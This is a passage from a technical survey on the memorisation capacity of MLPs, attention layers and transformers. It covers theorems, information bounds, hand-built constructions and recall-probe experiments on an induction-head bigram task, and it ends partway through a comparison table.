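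The proof requires $\sigma$ to be a polynomial of high enough degree, which excludes the nonlinearities in common use. Its logarithmic factors are also very large. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated that the proof guarantees fewer facts per parameter than the theoretical optimum by a factor of order $(\log N)^{11}$, which is more than a billion for 1,000 facts. The theorem therefore describes how capacity grows with size, but we can't use it to predict how many facts a particular MLP will hold.

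Nichani and colleagues froze random embeddings, trained matrices and ReLU MLPs on one-to-one associations, and searched for the largest number of associations, $N$, at which accuracy reached 99% at some point in training. $N \log N was proportional to $d^2$ for matrices and to $md$ for MLPs, as the theory predicts. When the keys instead shared 32 answers, the number of associations that an MLP could store was proportional to $md$ without the logarithm, which makes sense because the number of wrong answers no longer grew with $N$.

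The 99% criterion is more lenient than those in the theorems, which require every answer to be right. A memory with 1,000 associations can have 10 errors and still pass. This matters most for comparisons with the plain sum of outer products, where a few unlucky keys fail long before most others.

### The limit set by information

No memory of any design can do much better than this, because recalling $N$ random facts correctly, each with $M$ possible answers, takes at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. This counting argument doesn't cover what happens when the memory is too small.

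Suppose the memory has $B$ bits, and let $I_x$ be the information it holds about the answer for key $x$. Without the memory, the uncertainty about this answer is $\log_2 M$ bits, so the average error for the key, in bits, is at least $\log_2 M - I_x$. Because the answers are independent, information about one gives none about the others, so the $I_x$ add up to at most $B$. The total error over all keys is therefore at least $N \log_2 M - B$, which can be zero only if $B$ is at least $N \log_2 M$.

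At a load of $1/2$, a matrix stores $N \log_2 N = d^2/(2 \log 2)$ bits, or about 0.72 bits per parameter. The plain sum stores about 0.18. These figures leave out the embeddings, which Nichani and colleagues treat as given, since the rest of the network uses them too.

Some constructions can memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters. Nichani and colleagues point out that each of these parameters needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total number of bits is no smaller and the bound still holds. Gradient descent couldn't find such parameters at normal precision.

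### Common and rare facts

Some facts come up more often than others, so a memory too small to hold them all should keep the most common ones. In the argument about information, no $I_x$ can be larger than $\log_2 M$, so the best use of $B$ bits is to store the $B/\log_2 M$ most common facts completely and ignore the others. The remaining error is $\log_2 M$ times the probability that a query is about one of the facts left out.

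Nichani and colleagues apply this to a power law, where the $x$-th most common fact has frequency proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 1$. The frequencies of the facts after the $K$-th then add up to roughly $K^{1-\alpha}$, so the error can't fall faster than $B^{1-\alpha}$. An MLP that stores the most common facts reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

How much a larger memory helps depends strongly on $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 2$, a memory with the 1,000 most common facts covers more than 99.9% of queries. If $\alpha = 1.1$, the same memory misses about 47% of queries, and storing the million most common facts only halves that to about 24%.

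In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2024), Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti had already studied power laws for the case where the number of answers stays fixed as the number of keys grows. A matrix then has room for only about $d$ associations, because so many keys share an answer. If it stores the $d$ most common ones, the error falls roughly as $d^{1-\alpha}$. If each key had a different answer, the matrix would have room for about $d^2$ associations, and the error would fall as $d^{2(1-\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 2$, doubling $d$ halves the error in the first case and quarters it in the second.

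These are statements about the best possible memory, not about what gradient descent stores in a given number of steps.

### Building an MLP that stores given facts

The construction by Nichani and colleagues needs many more parameters than a trained MLP to store the same facts. This suggests that trained MLPs use a better method, and several researchers have tried to find one by writing down the weights directly.

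Dugan and colleagues asked how many parameters an MLP needs to be able to store every possible table of answers for a given set of keys, which is a harder test than storing random facts. A matrix does badly on this test because some tables have only two different answers, and it can store all of those only if there are at most $d$ keys.

The construction uses an MLP with two stages. The first stage is a small MLP that maps each key exactly to a short vector, which is a compressed form of the output for its answer. The second is a linear map that expands the short vector to $d$ dimensions. The short vectors only need a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$ to keep $N$ of them apart. Fitting $N$ keys to vectors of this size takes roughly $N \log N$ parameters, the same growth as in the information bound.

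To store the same number of facts, this MLP needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. Its size also grew with the number of facts at the same rate as MLPs trained by gradient descent, for all the embeddings that Dugan and colleagues tested. This makes it a plausible model of what trained MLPs do, but doesn't prove that they work the same way, since two different mechanisms can have the same growth rate.

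A second result applies to trained and constructed MLPs alike. Some sets of answers are harder to store than others because their vectors are difficult to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues measured this by

$$\rho = \min_i \max_{u} \min_{j \neq i} \frac{(v_i - v_j) \cdot u}{\|u\|\,\|v_i - v_j\|} .$$

For each answer $i$, we find the output $u$ that favours it most clearly over its closest competitor, and $\rho$ is the lowest result across all answers. The best output is often not the answer's own vector. If the first answer is $(1, 0)$ and the second is $(2, 0)$, the output $(1, 0)$ gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the second wins, but the output $(-1, 0)$ gives them $-1$ and $-2$, so the first wins. In experiments with stretched embeddings, $\rho$ explained over 97% of the variation in how large an MLP had to be. The largest overlap between any two answers, a more obvious measure, explained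 about 44% for constructed MLPs and 10% for trained ones.

When the embeddings extended much further in some directions than in others, rescaling them first and then building the rescaling into the MLP's weights made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller. It also reduced the size that trained MLPs needed. Training could in principle find the same weights without this help, but it doesn't, which shows that even a single MLP can learn fewer facts than it has the capacity to store.

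Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction, named after the "Hebbian" rule of storing associations as outer products. They used a gated MLP, a type common in current language models, in which each neuron multiplies two dot products. For an input $x$, neuron $r$ computes $(a_r \cdot x)(g_r \cdot x)$, with random vectors $a_r$ and $g_r$. The output weights are the plain sum of outer products between the stored values and the resulting $m$-dimensional vectors. This has the effect of squaring the overlaps between keys, much like a Hermite polynomial of degree two. For random embeddings, they proved that the smallest lead of any right answer is at least

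$$1 - C \sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. With $P$ parameters, the MLP can therefore store about $P / \log P$ facts, without the eleventh power of the logarithm. An improved version, which adapts the random vectors to the data, needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. Trained MLPs still do better than Garcia and colleagues' construction.

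They also showed that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own outputs, once we correct for correlations between its neurons. But this equivalence also holds for an MLP with random weights, as long as there are enough inputs, so it doesn't show that an MLP has stored any facts.

The size of the lead matters because attention copies small amounts of other tokens along with the key, so an MLP inside a transformer never receives a perfectly clean key. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect with sequences that contained one key among irrelevant tokens. They trained a block with attention only, froze it, and inserted trained MLPs of different widths. An MLP just wide enough to store every fact on its own still gave wrong answers inside the transformer. Accuracy became high only once the smallest lead was well above zero.

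According to their formula, storing the same facts with a guaranteed lead of $1/2$ takes four times as many parameters as storing them with a lead just above zero. A transformer may therefore be able to use far fewer facts than its MLP can store.

Both groups also used constructed MLPs to change the facts a small transformer recalls. Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. The transformer then gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, replacing the whole MLP scored about twice as high as the leading methods for editing the existing weights.

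## How do recall probes measure what a matrix has stored?

If we chose what a memory stores, we can test it by looking up every key and counting the right answers. In a transformer, training determines what each matrix stores, so an experimenter first has to guess which pairs a matrix might hold. A recall probe tests that guess. Bietti and colleagues used recall probes on a task simple enough that they could list the pairs for each trained matrix in advance.

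### The bigram task

This task, described earlier, combines Shakespeare's letter statistics with trigger letters whose successors change from sequence to sequence. Bietti and colleagues took the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of adjacent characters) from tiny Shakespeare, a small file of his plays whose text uses 65 distinct characters. Each sequence had 256 characters and, in most runs, one to five triggers.

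A model can store the ordinary bigrams in its weights, but to predict the character that follows a trigger, it has to copy that character from the prompt. The copying also relies on stored associations, because the weights determine which position the model copies from and how it turns the character there into a prediction.

In some runs the triggers also changed from sequence to sequence. A standard two-layer transformer predicted their successors with 95% accuracy, slightly less than for fixed triggers. With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for the trigger characters, which suggests that the attention layer had stored them. When the triggers changed, the head was active for every repeated character, and the model had to select either the copied character or the one that usually follows in Shakespeare.

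### Which pairs each matrix should store

Suppose the trigger "a" has the successor "b", and the model has read "a b ... a". In the first layer of the induction head, the position of "b" receives a transformed version of "a", which labels that position as coming after "a". In the second layer, the final "a" attends to positions with this label, copies "b" from there, and turns it into a prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this because the position of "b" has no label yet when the final "a" attends to earlier positions.

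Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer so that each step depended on one trained matrix. They froze the embeddings, position vectors and unembedding at random values with $d = 128$, and replaced each pair of query and key matrices with a single matrix. They also froze the first layer's output-value matrix $G_1$, which makes the label, and the second layer's value matrix $G_2$. Because both are random, they turn each embedding into a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the others.

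This leaves four matrices to train. If $e_a$ is the embedding of character $a$, $z_a$ its unembedding vector and $p_t$ the vector for position $t$, they should store the following pairs:

| Trained matrix | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$, first-layer attention | $p_{t-1}$ | $p_t$ |
| $K_2$, second-layer attention | $G_1 e_a$ | $e_a$ |
| $O$, second-layer output | $G_2 e_b$ | $z_b$ |
| $F$, feed-forward layer | $e_a$ | all $z_b$, each weighted by $\log \pi(b \mid a)$ |

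Here, $\pi(b \mid a)$ is the probability that $b$ follows $a$ in Shakespeare. $K_1$ links each position to the next, $K_2$ links the label for "a" to "a" itself, and $O$ links the copied "b" to the output "b". $F$ holds the ordinary bigrams, and in this model it is a plain matrix rather than an MLP with a nonlinearity.

### The formula

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a list of $N$ pairs, each consisting of a key $i$ and its intended value $j$. The recall score of a matrix $W$ is

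$$R(W) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{l}\; v_l^\top W u_i = j\Big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the intended value scores highest among all candidates $l$, and as 0 otherwise. The probe has no parameters of its own and needs no training.

For example, suppose a matrix should store the capitals of four countries and gives these scores:

| Key | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Oslo |
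|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Italy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Spain | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Norway | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The right capital scores highest for France, Italy and Spain, but Paris scores highest for Norway, so $R = 3/4 = 0.75$. A random matrix would get each country right with a probability of 1/4, so its expected score is 0.25, but with only four keys it has about a 5% probability of scoring 0.75 or higher. With 65 keys and 65 candidates, the expected score is about 0.015, and a high score is practically impossible to get by luck.

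The formula doesn't work for $F$, because each character has many possible successors. Bietti and colleagues instead turned the scores from $F$ into probabilities and measured how far these were from the Shakespeare frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical.

### The order in which the matrices fill

Bietti and colleagues first studied the induction head alone. They removed $F$, trained only on the tokens that follow a trigger after its first occurrence, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps. While $O$ was frozen, $K_1$ and $K_2$ learned nothing. $O$ could learn its pairs even when attention was still spread almost evenly over the sequence, although the model's predictions remained poor. Once $O$ had learned its pairs, learning $K_2$ before $K_1$ was easier than the reverse. Training all three together gave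 nearly perfect accuracy.

When Bietti and colleagues trained on all characters and included $F$, the model learned the ordinary bigrams before the induction head worked. The recall score of $O$ also rose early, with only a small effect on the predictions, while the scores of the attention matrices took longer to rise.

Learning was slower when there were fewer triggers or when the fixed triggers were rare. The probes suggested that the delay came from $O$, which stored its pairs more slowly because it had fewer successors to learn from. Varying the triggers instead of fixing them also slowed learning, but this delay seemed to come from the attention matrices, since $K_2$ had to store every character that could be a trigger. When Bietti and colleagues drew the successors from Shakespeare's bigrams instead of uniformly, $O$ and $K_2$ stored their pairs less well, while $K_1$'s recall score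 was similar. The researchers suspect that $F$ already predicted many of these successors, which left less error for the induction head to correct.

The recall scores developed similarly when the experiment was repeated with trained embeddings, layer normalisation and an MLP instead of $F$, so the results don't depend on the frozen embeddings.

### Why the output matrix comes first

The gradient explains this order. As we saw for sums of keys, the first gradient step pairs each answer with the average input for that answer, minus the average of all inputs. For $O$, the input is at first an average over the whole sequence. Suppose this sequence has 256 characters, and all except the trigger and its successor are random. The right answer appears about five times and any other character about four times, with random variation of about two. The extra occurrence doesn't help predict a single sequence,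 but over many sequences the variation averages out and the extra occurrence remains. This is enough for $O$ to learn to turn a copied "b" into the output "b". Bietti and colleagues found that an estimate based on the first gradient step already picked up a useful signal from tens of thousands of characters.

The gradient for $K_2$ depends on $O$. Attending to the right position reduces the loss only if the character copied from there raises the score of the right answer, and this doesn't happen before $O$ has learned anything. Once $O$ has started to learn, the gradient strengthens attention to positions that contain the right answer. The first layer still attends evenly to everything before each position, so the label at position $t$ is an average over $t$ characters. If the trigger first appears halfway through a sequence of 256 characters, its label has a weight of about 0.008 at the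 next position but only about 0.003 on average over all positions. $K_2$ learns which label to match from this small difference.

$K_1$ comes last because a sharper label is only useful once $K_2$ can find it. For $K_1$, the first step gives the pair of positions $t-1$ and $t$ a strength roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the trigger first appears at } t-1)}{t}.$$

Even if every first position were equally likely, the pair at position 200 would be only a tenth as strong as the one at position 20. But triggers usually appear early, so the strength falls faster than that. The probes showed the same pattern, with $K_1$ learning the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones.

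Bietti and colleagues proved that three such steps, one for each matrix, are enough to learn the induction head. The proof assumes unlimited data, a single trigger, uniform probabilities, and matrices that start at zero and are trained one after the other. It therefore explains the order found in the experiments but doesn't prove that ordinary training has to follow it.

### Storing "one position back"

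The weakness at late positions arises because this transformer uses a separate vector for each position, so $K_1$ has to learn 255 pairs, such as "199 comes before 200". Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, used relative positions, where the vectors stand for distances. $K_1$ then only has to link each possible trigger to the vector for "one position back", and they proved that after one gradient step the strength of this link does not depend on the position.

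Both versions were trained on sequences of 256 characters. $K_1$ stored over 90% of its pairs with relative positions, but with absolute positions it failed to store most of the pairs between positions 128 and 256. The two scores are not quite comparable, because one counts characters and the other counts positions, and the relative version has far fewer pairs to learn.

Relative positions also have a disadvantage. Because the key is now a character, $K_1$ works only for characters it has learned as triggers. With absolute positions, it can attend to the previous position whatever the character is.

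### What a recall score depends on

A recall score can mislead if the list of pairs is wrong or incomplete. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, the measures for both $O$ and $F$ got slightly worse late in training, though the matrices had not necessarily forgotten anything. The researchers suggest that $F$ had begun to use the output of the induction head, in which case the original list no longer described what $F$ stored. A matrix can also store pairs that aren't on the list. According to the gradient calculation, $O$ at first also links labels from the first layer to outputs, and the probe doesn't count these. One way to look for such pairs is to calculate scores for all combinations of plausible keys and values, as Bietti and colleagues did for the trained matrices.

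The score also depends on the list of candidates. In the example of the four capitals, it would rise from 0.75 to 1 if Paris were not a candidate for Norway. It would instead fall to 0.5 if we added Turin as a fifth candidate and Turin scored 0.45 for Italy. Adding candidates can never raise the score, so recall scores for different lists are hard to compare. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), which tests recall of pairs given within an episode rather than stored in trained weights, reports the list and the chance level together. With 32 candidates, chance is 0.031, and a model must score above 0.094 to count as having learned the task. A model with a matrix as its memory scored 0.9995, while a transformer stayed at about 0.028 even though its training loss fell.

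The chance score can be higher than one divided by the number of candidates. If 90% of the keys share an answer, a matrix that returns this answer for every key scores 0.9. Two useful controls are running the same probe on the untrained matrix and comparing the score with that of the best constant answer.

For attention matrices, the result also depends on which positions the probe compares. As printed, the formula by Bietti and colleagues takes an earlier position as the key for $K_1$ and finds the later position with the highest score. An attention head instead compares the earlier positions for a given current position, so the two can give different results. Suppose $K_1$ has learned every pair correctly, and we then add a large constant to all the scores that involve position 1. Position 1 still has its highest score with position 2, so measured recall remains perfect, but every later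 position now attends to position 1. Wang and Sato's version of the probe compares earlier positions for each current one, as the head does.

### The size of the lead

In the table of capitals, Madrid leads by 1.70 and Rome by 0.05, but both count as correct. The answer for Norway counts as wrong, although Oslo is only 0.05 behind Paris. Multiplying the whole matrix by 0.001 doesn't change the recall score.

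The model's output depends strongly on these differences. With 65 candidates, a right answer that leads all the others by 0.05 gets a probability of about 1.6%, hardly more than the 1.5% from random guessing. With a lead of 10, it gets over 99%.

Attention has the same problem. In one of the models that Wang and Sato constructed by hand, each correct pair in $K_1$ has a score of 1 and each wrong pair a score of 0. A recall probe would give this matrix a perfect score. But at position $t$, softmax gives the previous position a weight of only

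$$\frac{e}{t - 1 + e},$$

which is about 2.7% at position 100, so the head mostly averages over everything else. If the correct pairs have a score of 10 instead, the weight rises to 99.6%. This is why Wang and Sato also analysed a version with stronger associations.

It is therefore better to report the lead of each right answer, including negative leads, along with the recall score. Bietti and colleagues' plots of the trained matrices show how much the strength of associations can vary even when most pairs are correct. In $K_2$, some triggers had weaker associations than others, apparently because capital letters are rarer than lowercase ones and served as triggers less often. In $O$, the strengths were nearly equal, as we would expect when successors are drawn uniformly.

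### Stored pairs that the model doesn't use

A matrix can store a pair without affecting the model's answers. Early in training, for example, $O$ stored many of the right pairs, but the attention heads did not yet send it the right inputs.

A model can also predict well despite a low recall score. Wang and Sato trained models on sequences of 128 characters and tested them on 256. Over the longer sequences, the models with absolute positions scored only 0.20 on how well the first layer attended to the previous position, yet they correctly predicted 79% of the triggers' successors. One likely reason is that a model can copy from any earlier occurrence of a trigger, and the first one usually comes early, where $K_1$ works best. A recall probe weights every position equally, although the model relies on some much more than others.

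To find out whether the model uses a pair, we have to change the matrix and run the model again. If the keys and the values are nearly orthonormal, we can remove the pair $(i,j)$ by replacing $W$ with

$$W' = W - (v_j^\top W u_i)\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

This reduces the pair's score to about zero and hardly changes the other pairs' scores. If the model still gives the same answer for key $i$, it must get that answer from somewhere else. If the answer changes, the model needed this matrix to give the original answer, at least with the rest of the model unchanged.

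### Replacing the whole matrix

A stronger test replaces the trained matrix with one built from the listed pairs alone. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, did this with a one-layer transformer on a different task. Each token stood for a string of bits, such as 000 or 101. For each prompt, they chose a hidden target token and sampled other tokens, half of them at random and the rest mostly from tokens that differed from the target in only a few bits. The model had to predict the target.

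They constructed a value matrix that links every token to the tokens that differ from it in exactly one bit:

$$W = \sum_a e_a \Big(\sum_{b \,\sim\, a} e_b\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $b \sim a$ means that $a$ and $b$ differ in one bit. If the prompt contains 001, 010 and 100 once each, the token 000 gets three points, one for each of them. The token 011 gets only two, from 001 and 010, and 111 gets none, so the model predicts 000.

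Jiang and colleagues trained the transformer, replaced its value matrix with the constructed sum of outer products, and measured the accuracy again. As a control, they used a matrix of the same form that linked each token to randomly chosen tokens. The constructed matrix reduced accuracy much less than the random one did, so it is unlikely that just any sum of outer products would have worked. The main directions of the constructed matrix were also closer to those of the trained matrix than the main directions of the random matrix or an untrained one were.

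In another control, they fixed the value matrix as the identity during training, so that it passed on its input unchanged. With short prompts, the model was considerably less accurate, which suggests that the embeddings and attention cannot fully make up for the lack of a trained value matrix.

The replacement shows that the listed pairs are largely sufficient for the task, given the rest of the trained model. It doesn't show that the trained matrix contains only these pairs, or that it gives them the same strengths. The transformer also had only one layer and no residual connections, so the information had no other path to the output. As far as I know, the equivalent test for the task by Bietti and colleagues would replace $K_1$, $K_2$ and $O$ with the sums of outer products from their table of pairs.

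### Linear readouts and direct questions

If we don't know the right keys and values, we can fit a linear readout, a linear map trained to predict the answer from a hidden vector. It can find information stored in a form we didn't anticipate, but it can also learn the associations itself. Suppose we take the 65 random embeddings from the bigram task, assign an arbitrary answer to each, and fit a readout. The embeddings have 128 dimensions and are almost certainly linearly independent, so the readout can get all 65 answers right even though the model has stored none of them.

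A fitted readout can memorise answers itself, so we fit it on some of the keys and test it on others. If the answers are random and independent, those for the first group give no information about those for the second, so the readout can beat chance on the test keys only if the hidden vectors already contain the answers. Fitting a second readout to shuffled answers shows how much a readout can memorise on its own. A recall probe doesn't need these precautions because it has nothing to fit.

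The simplest alternative is to ask the model a question, but then the result depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When they put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front, it completed the sentence with "Chicago". They ran similar tests with about 22,000 prompts on several models of up to seven billion parameters. The false answer overtook the true one more often when they mentioned it beforehand, and still more often when they repeated the sentence that mentioned it. The weights were the same each time, so the stored associations can't have disappeared when the answers changed.

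Wang and Sato's analysis of the bigram task shows how a prompt can override a stored association. In their model with strong associations, the score of character $b$ after $q$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(b \mid q) + \tau\, f_b ,$$

where $f_b$ is the share of earlier occurrences of $q$ that $b$ followed, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head. Suppose $\tau = 5$, the usual successor of $q$ has a stored probability of 0.6, and "x" and "y" have stored probabilities of 0.01 each. If "x" always follows $q$ in the prompt, it scores about 0.4 and beats the usual successor, which scores about $-0.5$. If "x" and "y" follow it equally often, each scores only about $-2.1$, and the stored answer wins.

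Wang and Sato tested this with a two-layer transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They gave it prompts that paired a capital with two wrong countries. The model usually chose the more frequent of the two, but it was more likely to answer from its weights when both appeared equally often or when one appeared almost every time. Wang and Sato attribute the second result to differences in the stored probabilities.

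## How many facts can a whole transformer hold in theory?

The subject and relation of a fact appear at different positions in a sentence, among other words. A transformer has to find both and combine them before a matrix or an MLP can look up the answer. Nichani and colleagues designed a recall task that includes this step. They proved that a one-layer transformer can solve it with roughly as many parameters as there are facts, and that either the attention heads or the MLP can hold the facts.

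### A fact hidden among noise

The task has $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and a fixed table with one answer for each of the $SR$ pairs. Every prompt has $T$ tokens, and the last is always the same end marker. One subject and one relation appear at random earlier positions, and random noise tokens fill the rest. For example, the prompt might be "lamp capital seven green France cup END", and the correct answer "Paris". The order of the words before the end marker doesn't affect the answer.

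We assume that no two relations share an answer, as with capitals and presidents. An answer that goes with both "France" and "capital" must then be the capital of France. Without this assumption, the two words might not be enough. Suppose Ada comes from Paris and works in Rome, while Ben comes from Rome. Paris and Rome then both go with "Ada" and with "home town", so those two words don't identify Ada's home town. We write $D$ for the largest number of different answers that any one relation has.

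### How the heads filter out the noise

Nichani and colleagues wrote down the weights by hand. They divided the subjects and relations into sets and assigned each set $Z$ to an attention head with the key-query matrix

$$\beta \Big( \sum_{z \in Z} e_z + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_{\text{END}} \Big) e_{\text{END}}^\top ,$$

where $e_z$ is the embedding of token $z$ and $\beta$ is a large number. The model makes its prediction at the end marker. From there, the head gives a score of about $\beta$ to a token in $Z$, about $\beta/2$ to the end marker itself, and about zero to everything else. If the prompt contains a token from $Z$, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the end marker, which its output-value matrix maps to zero, so the head adds nothing. With $\beta = 20$ and 32 tokens, a token from $Z$ gets over 99.99% of the weight, and if there is none, the end marker gets about 99.9%.

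These numbers ignore the small overlaps between random embeddings, which add an error of about $\beta\sqrt{|Z|/d}$ to each score. The head has to distinguish scores that differ by only about $\beta/2$, so $|Z|$ must be smaller than $d$ by some logarithmic factor.

### Facts in the attention heads

The first construction has no MLP. Each head's output-value matrix links each token in the head's set to all the answers that go with it, so the scores from the subject and the relation add up, as in the earlier example of "France" and "capital".

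Interference changes each of these contributions by at most $1/5$. The right answer gets at least $4/5$ from each of the two heads, so it scores at least $8/5$. Any other answer goes with at most one of the two words, so it scores at most $6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5$.

This works under two conditions, apart from logarithmic factors:

- $Hd_h$ has to be at least $S + R$. Everything a head copies passes through $d_h$ dimensions, so it can keep only about $d_h$ tokens apart, and the heads together have to cover all subjects and relations. Twelve heads with 64 dimensions do as well as six with 128.
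- $d$ has to be at least as large as both $R$ and $D$. For "France", the head outputs the sum of up to $R$ answers, and for "capital" the sum of up to $D$ answers. If $d$ is too small, other answers also get high scores.

The heads have $4Hdd_h$ parameters in total. If $S \geq R \geq D$, the smallest model that meets both conditions has at most eight parameters per fact, ignoring the logarithms. It needs many more per fact if each relation has many answers. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts, but $d$ has to be at least 1,000 and $Hd_h$ at least 1,010. The heads then need about four million parameters, or 400 per fact.

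The logarithmic factors are also large. The formal conditions include the sixth power of a logarithm, which exceeds 100,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Like the theorem about single MLPs, this one describes how the required size grows but can't predict a particular model's capacity.

### Facts in the MLP

In the second construction, the heads only filter and copy. Several heads share each set so that together they have enough dimensions to pass on an embedding unchanged. The MLP receives the sum of the subject and relation embeddings and must return the answer.

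Its output vectors use a version of the Hermite polynomials described earlier, with one power for the subject and one for the relation. If $a(s', r')$ is the answer for subject $s'$ and relation $r'$, the output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(e_s + e_r) \approx c \sum_{s', r'} (e_s \cdot e_{s'})^p\, (e_r \cdot e_{r'})^k\; e_{a(s', r')} .$$

The proof places subjects and relations in separate halves of the space so they don't interfere. Because the formula multiplies the two overlaps, a stored fact contributes only if both its subject and its relation match. When we ask for the currency of France, the fact about its capital has the right subject but the wrong relation. If the relations' overlap is 0.05 and $k = 3$, the capital fact's weight is about 0.0001. This argument doesn't need disjoint answer sets, so Ada's home town would not be a problem.

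| | Facts in the heads | Facts in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Head dimensions, $Hd_h$ | at least $S + R$ | at least $S + R$ |
| Embedding dimension, $d$ | at least $R$ and $D$ | a small power of $S$ and $R$ |
| MLP width, $m$ | no MLP | at least the number of facts with the same answer |
| Size of the memory | $Hdd_h$ at least $SR$, if $R \geq D$ | $md$ at least $SR$ |

The condition on the width comes from averaging over a limited number of neurons. Each stored fact adds a small random error in the direction of its answer. If many facts have the same answer, their errors add up, and only more neurons can reduce them. On average, about $S/D$ facts share each answer.

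### Experiments with trained transformers

Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on random facts. Each shape had a fixed number of heads, and its total head dimension and MLP width were fixed multiples of $d$. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts on which it reached 99% accuracy. The sets had equal numbers of subjects and relations, with 8 answers per relation, and the prompts were 32 tokens long. The size of the largest set grew in proportion to the number of attention and MLP parameters, whatever the shape. The same was true when each relation had as many answers as there were subjects, and when there were far more subjects than relations.

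Another experiment varied the sizes of the attention part and the MLP while keeping the facts the same. There were 1,024 facts, one for each pairing of 32 subjects with 32 relations, and each relation had 8 possible answers. A model with a smaller MLP could still get nearly all the facts right if it had more attention parameters. A larger MLP could also make up for a smaller attention part, but not if the attention part was too small. We would expect this limit if the heads need about $S + R = 64$ dimensions to find the subject and the relation.

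The theorems require either the attention heads or the MLP to be large enough to hold all the facts. The trained models only needed the two to be large enough in total, which suggests that they can divide the facts between them. We can't tell from accuracy alone how a given model divides them.

### The fewest bits that could hold the facts

Some information is shared by many facts, so a model doesn't need to store it separately for each one. If a model has learned which tokens are capitals, it only has to choose among those for each country. Nichani and colleagues proved a lower bound that counts both parts. With $M$ tokens in the vocabulary and random answer sets, a model that makes no errors needs at least

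$$SR \log_2 D + (1 - c)\, RD \log_2 (M/D) \text{ bits}$$

for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, provided there are enough subjects. The first term is for choosing each fact's answer, and the second is for learning which answers belong to each relation.

Suppose there are 10,000 subjects, 10 relations, 100 answers per relation and 50,000 tokens. The first term is about 660,000 bits and the second is at most 9,000. Storing each fact as a choice among all 50,000 tokens, without using the answer sets, would take about 1.56 million bits. The number of facts a model can hold therefore depends heavily on how many answers are plausible.

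### Arbitrary sequences and labels

In an older line of theory, the whole prompt is the key, and the question is how many parameters a transformer needs to give the right label to any $N$ sequences, whatever their labels are. The answers range from about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters to $N$ times the vocabulary size, because the theorems differ in the outputs they require and the assumptions they make.

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, studied a single attention layer without an MLP. It has to return a chosen vector for each sequence of $T$ tokens, where $T < d$. They proved that it can memorise at least

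$$H\big(\min(T, d_h) - 1\big) + 1$$

sequences, so this guarantee grows linearly with the number of heads. With the 12 heads and 64 dimensions per head of small GPT-2 and sequences of at least 64 tokens, it comes to 757 sequences. The proof adds one head at a time and gives each head its own group of sequences. The new head's softmax puts almost all its weight on one token for the earlier groups, so it hardly disturbs what the previous heads have stored.

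The theorem assumes that the tokens within each sequence have linearly independent vectors, and that any $T$ of the vectors at the predicting position are linearly independent. In experiments with image models, Mahdavi and colleagues found that the second assumption holds after one layer. That assumption fails for the input to the recall task, where every prompt ends with the same marker, so these vectors are all identical.

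Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, studied transformers that must reproduce an arbitrary probability distribution over all $M$ tokens for each of $N$ different contexts, which is harder than predicting only the right token. Each distribution has $M - 1$ free numbers, so a model with $P$ parameters can match at most about $P/(M-1)$ of them. They proved that a one-layer transformer reaches this limit up to a constant factor, even with one head and an embedding dimension of one. Attention turns each context into a different number, and a wide enough MLP can then map these numbers to any outputs.

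For a model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of small GPT-2, the limit is about 2,500 contexts. The model could store more facts than that, because the theorem requires exact values for all 50,000 probabilities in each context, and a fact only requires one token to score highest.

At the other extreme, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, needed only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters to store one label for each of $N$ sequences. They assume that different tokens have clearly separated vectors, and that sequences with the same tokens and the same last token have the same label. The construction has three steps:

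1. A feed-forward network turns each token into a number, such as 1 for "France", 2 for "Italy", 10 for "capital" and 20 for "currency".
2. A single attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. The sum for France and "capital" is 11 and for Italy and "currency" 22, so every combination can have its own value.
3. A second feed-forward network maps each value to its label.

The attention layer here gives every position the same weight, so it doesn't select anything. The network is also unlike any practical language model, since its layers are at most 14 numbers wide and its depth grows with $\sqrt{N}$. For a million sequences, it has about 1,000 layers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

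If every token in the sequence needs its own label, the number of labels rises from $N$ to $TN$ and the number of parameters to about $\sqrt{TN}$. Kim and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023 using $2T$ attention layers, and Kajitsuka and Sato later showed that one layer is enough.

| | Output | Parameters, up to constants and logarithms | Attention layers | Main assumption |
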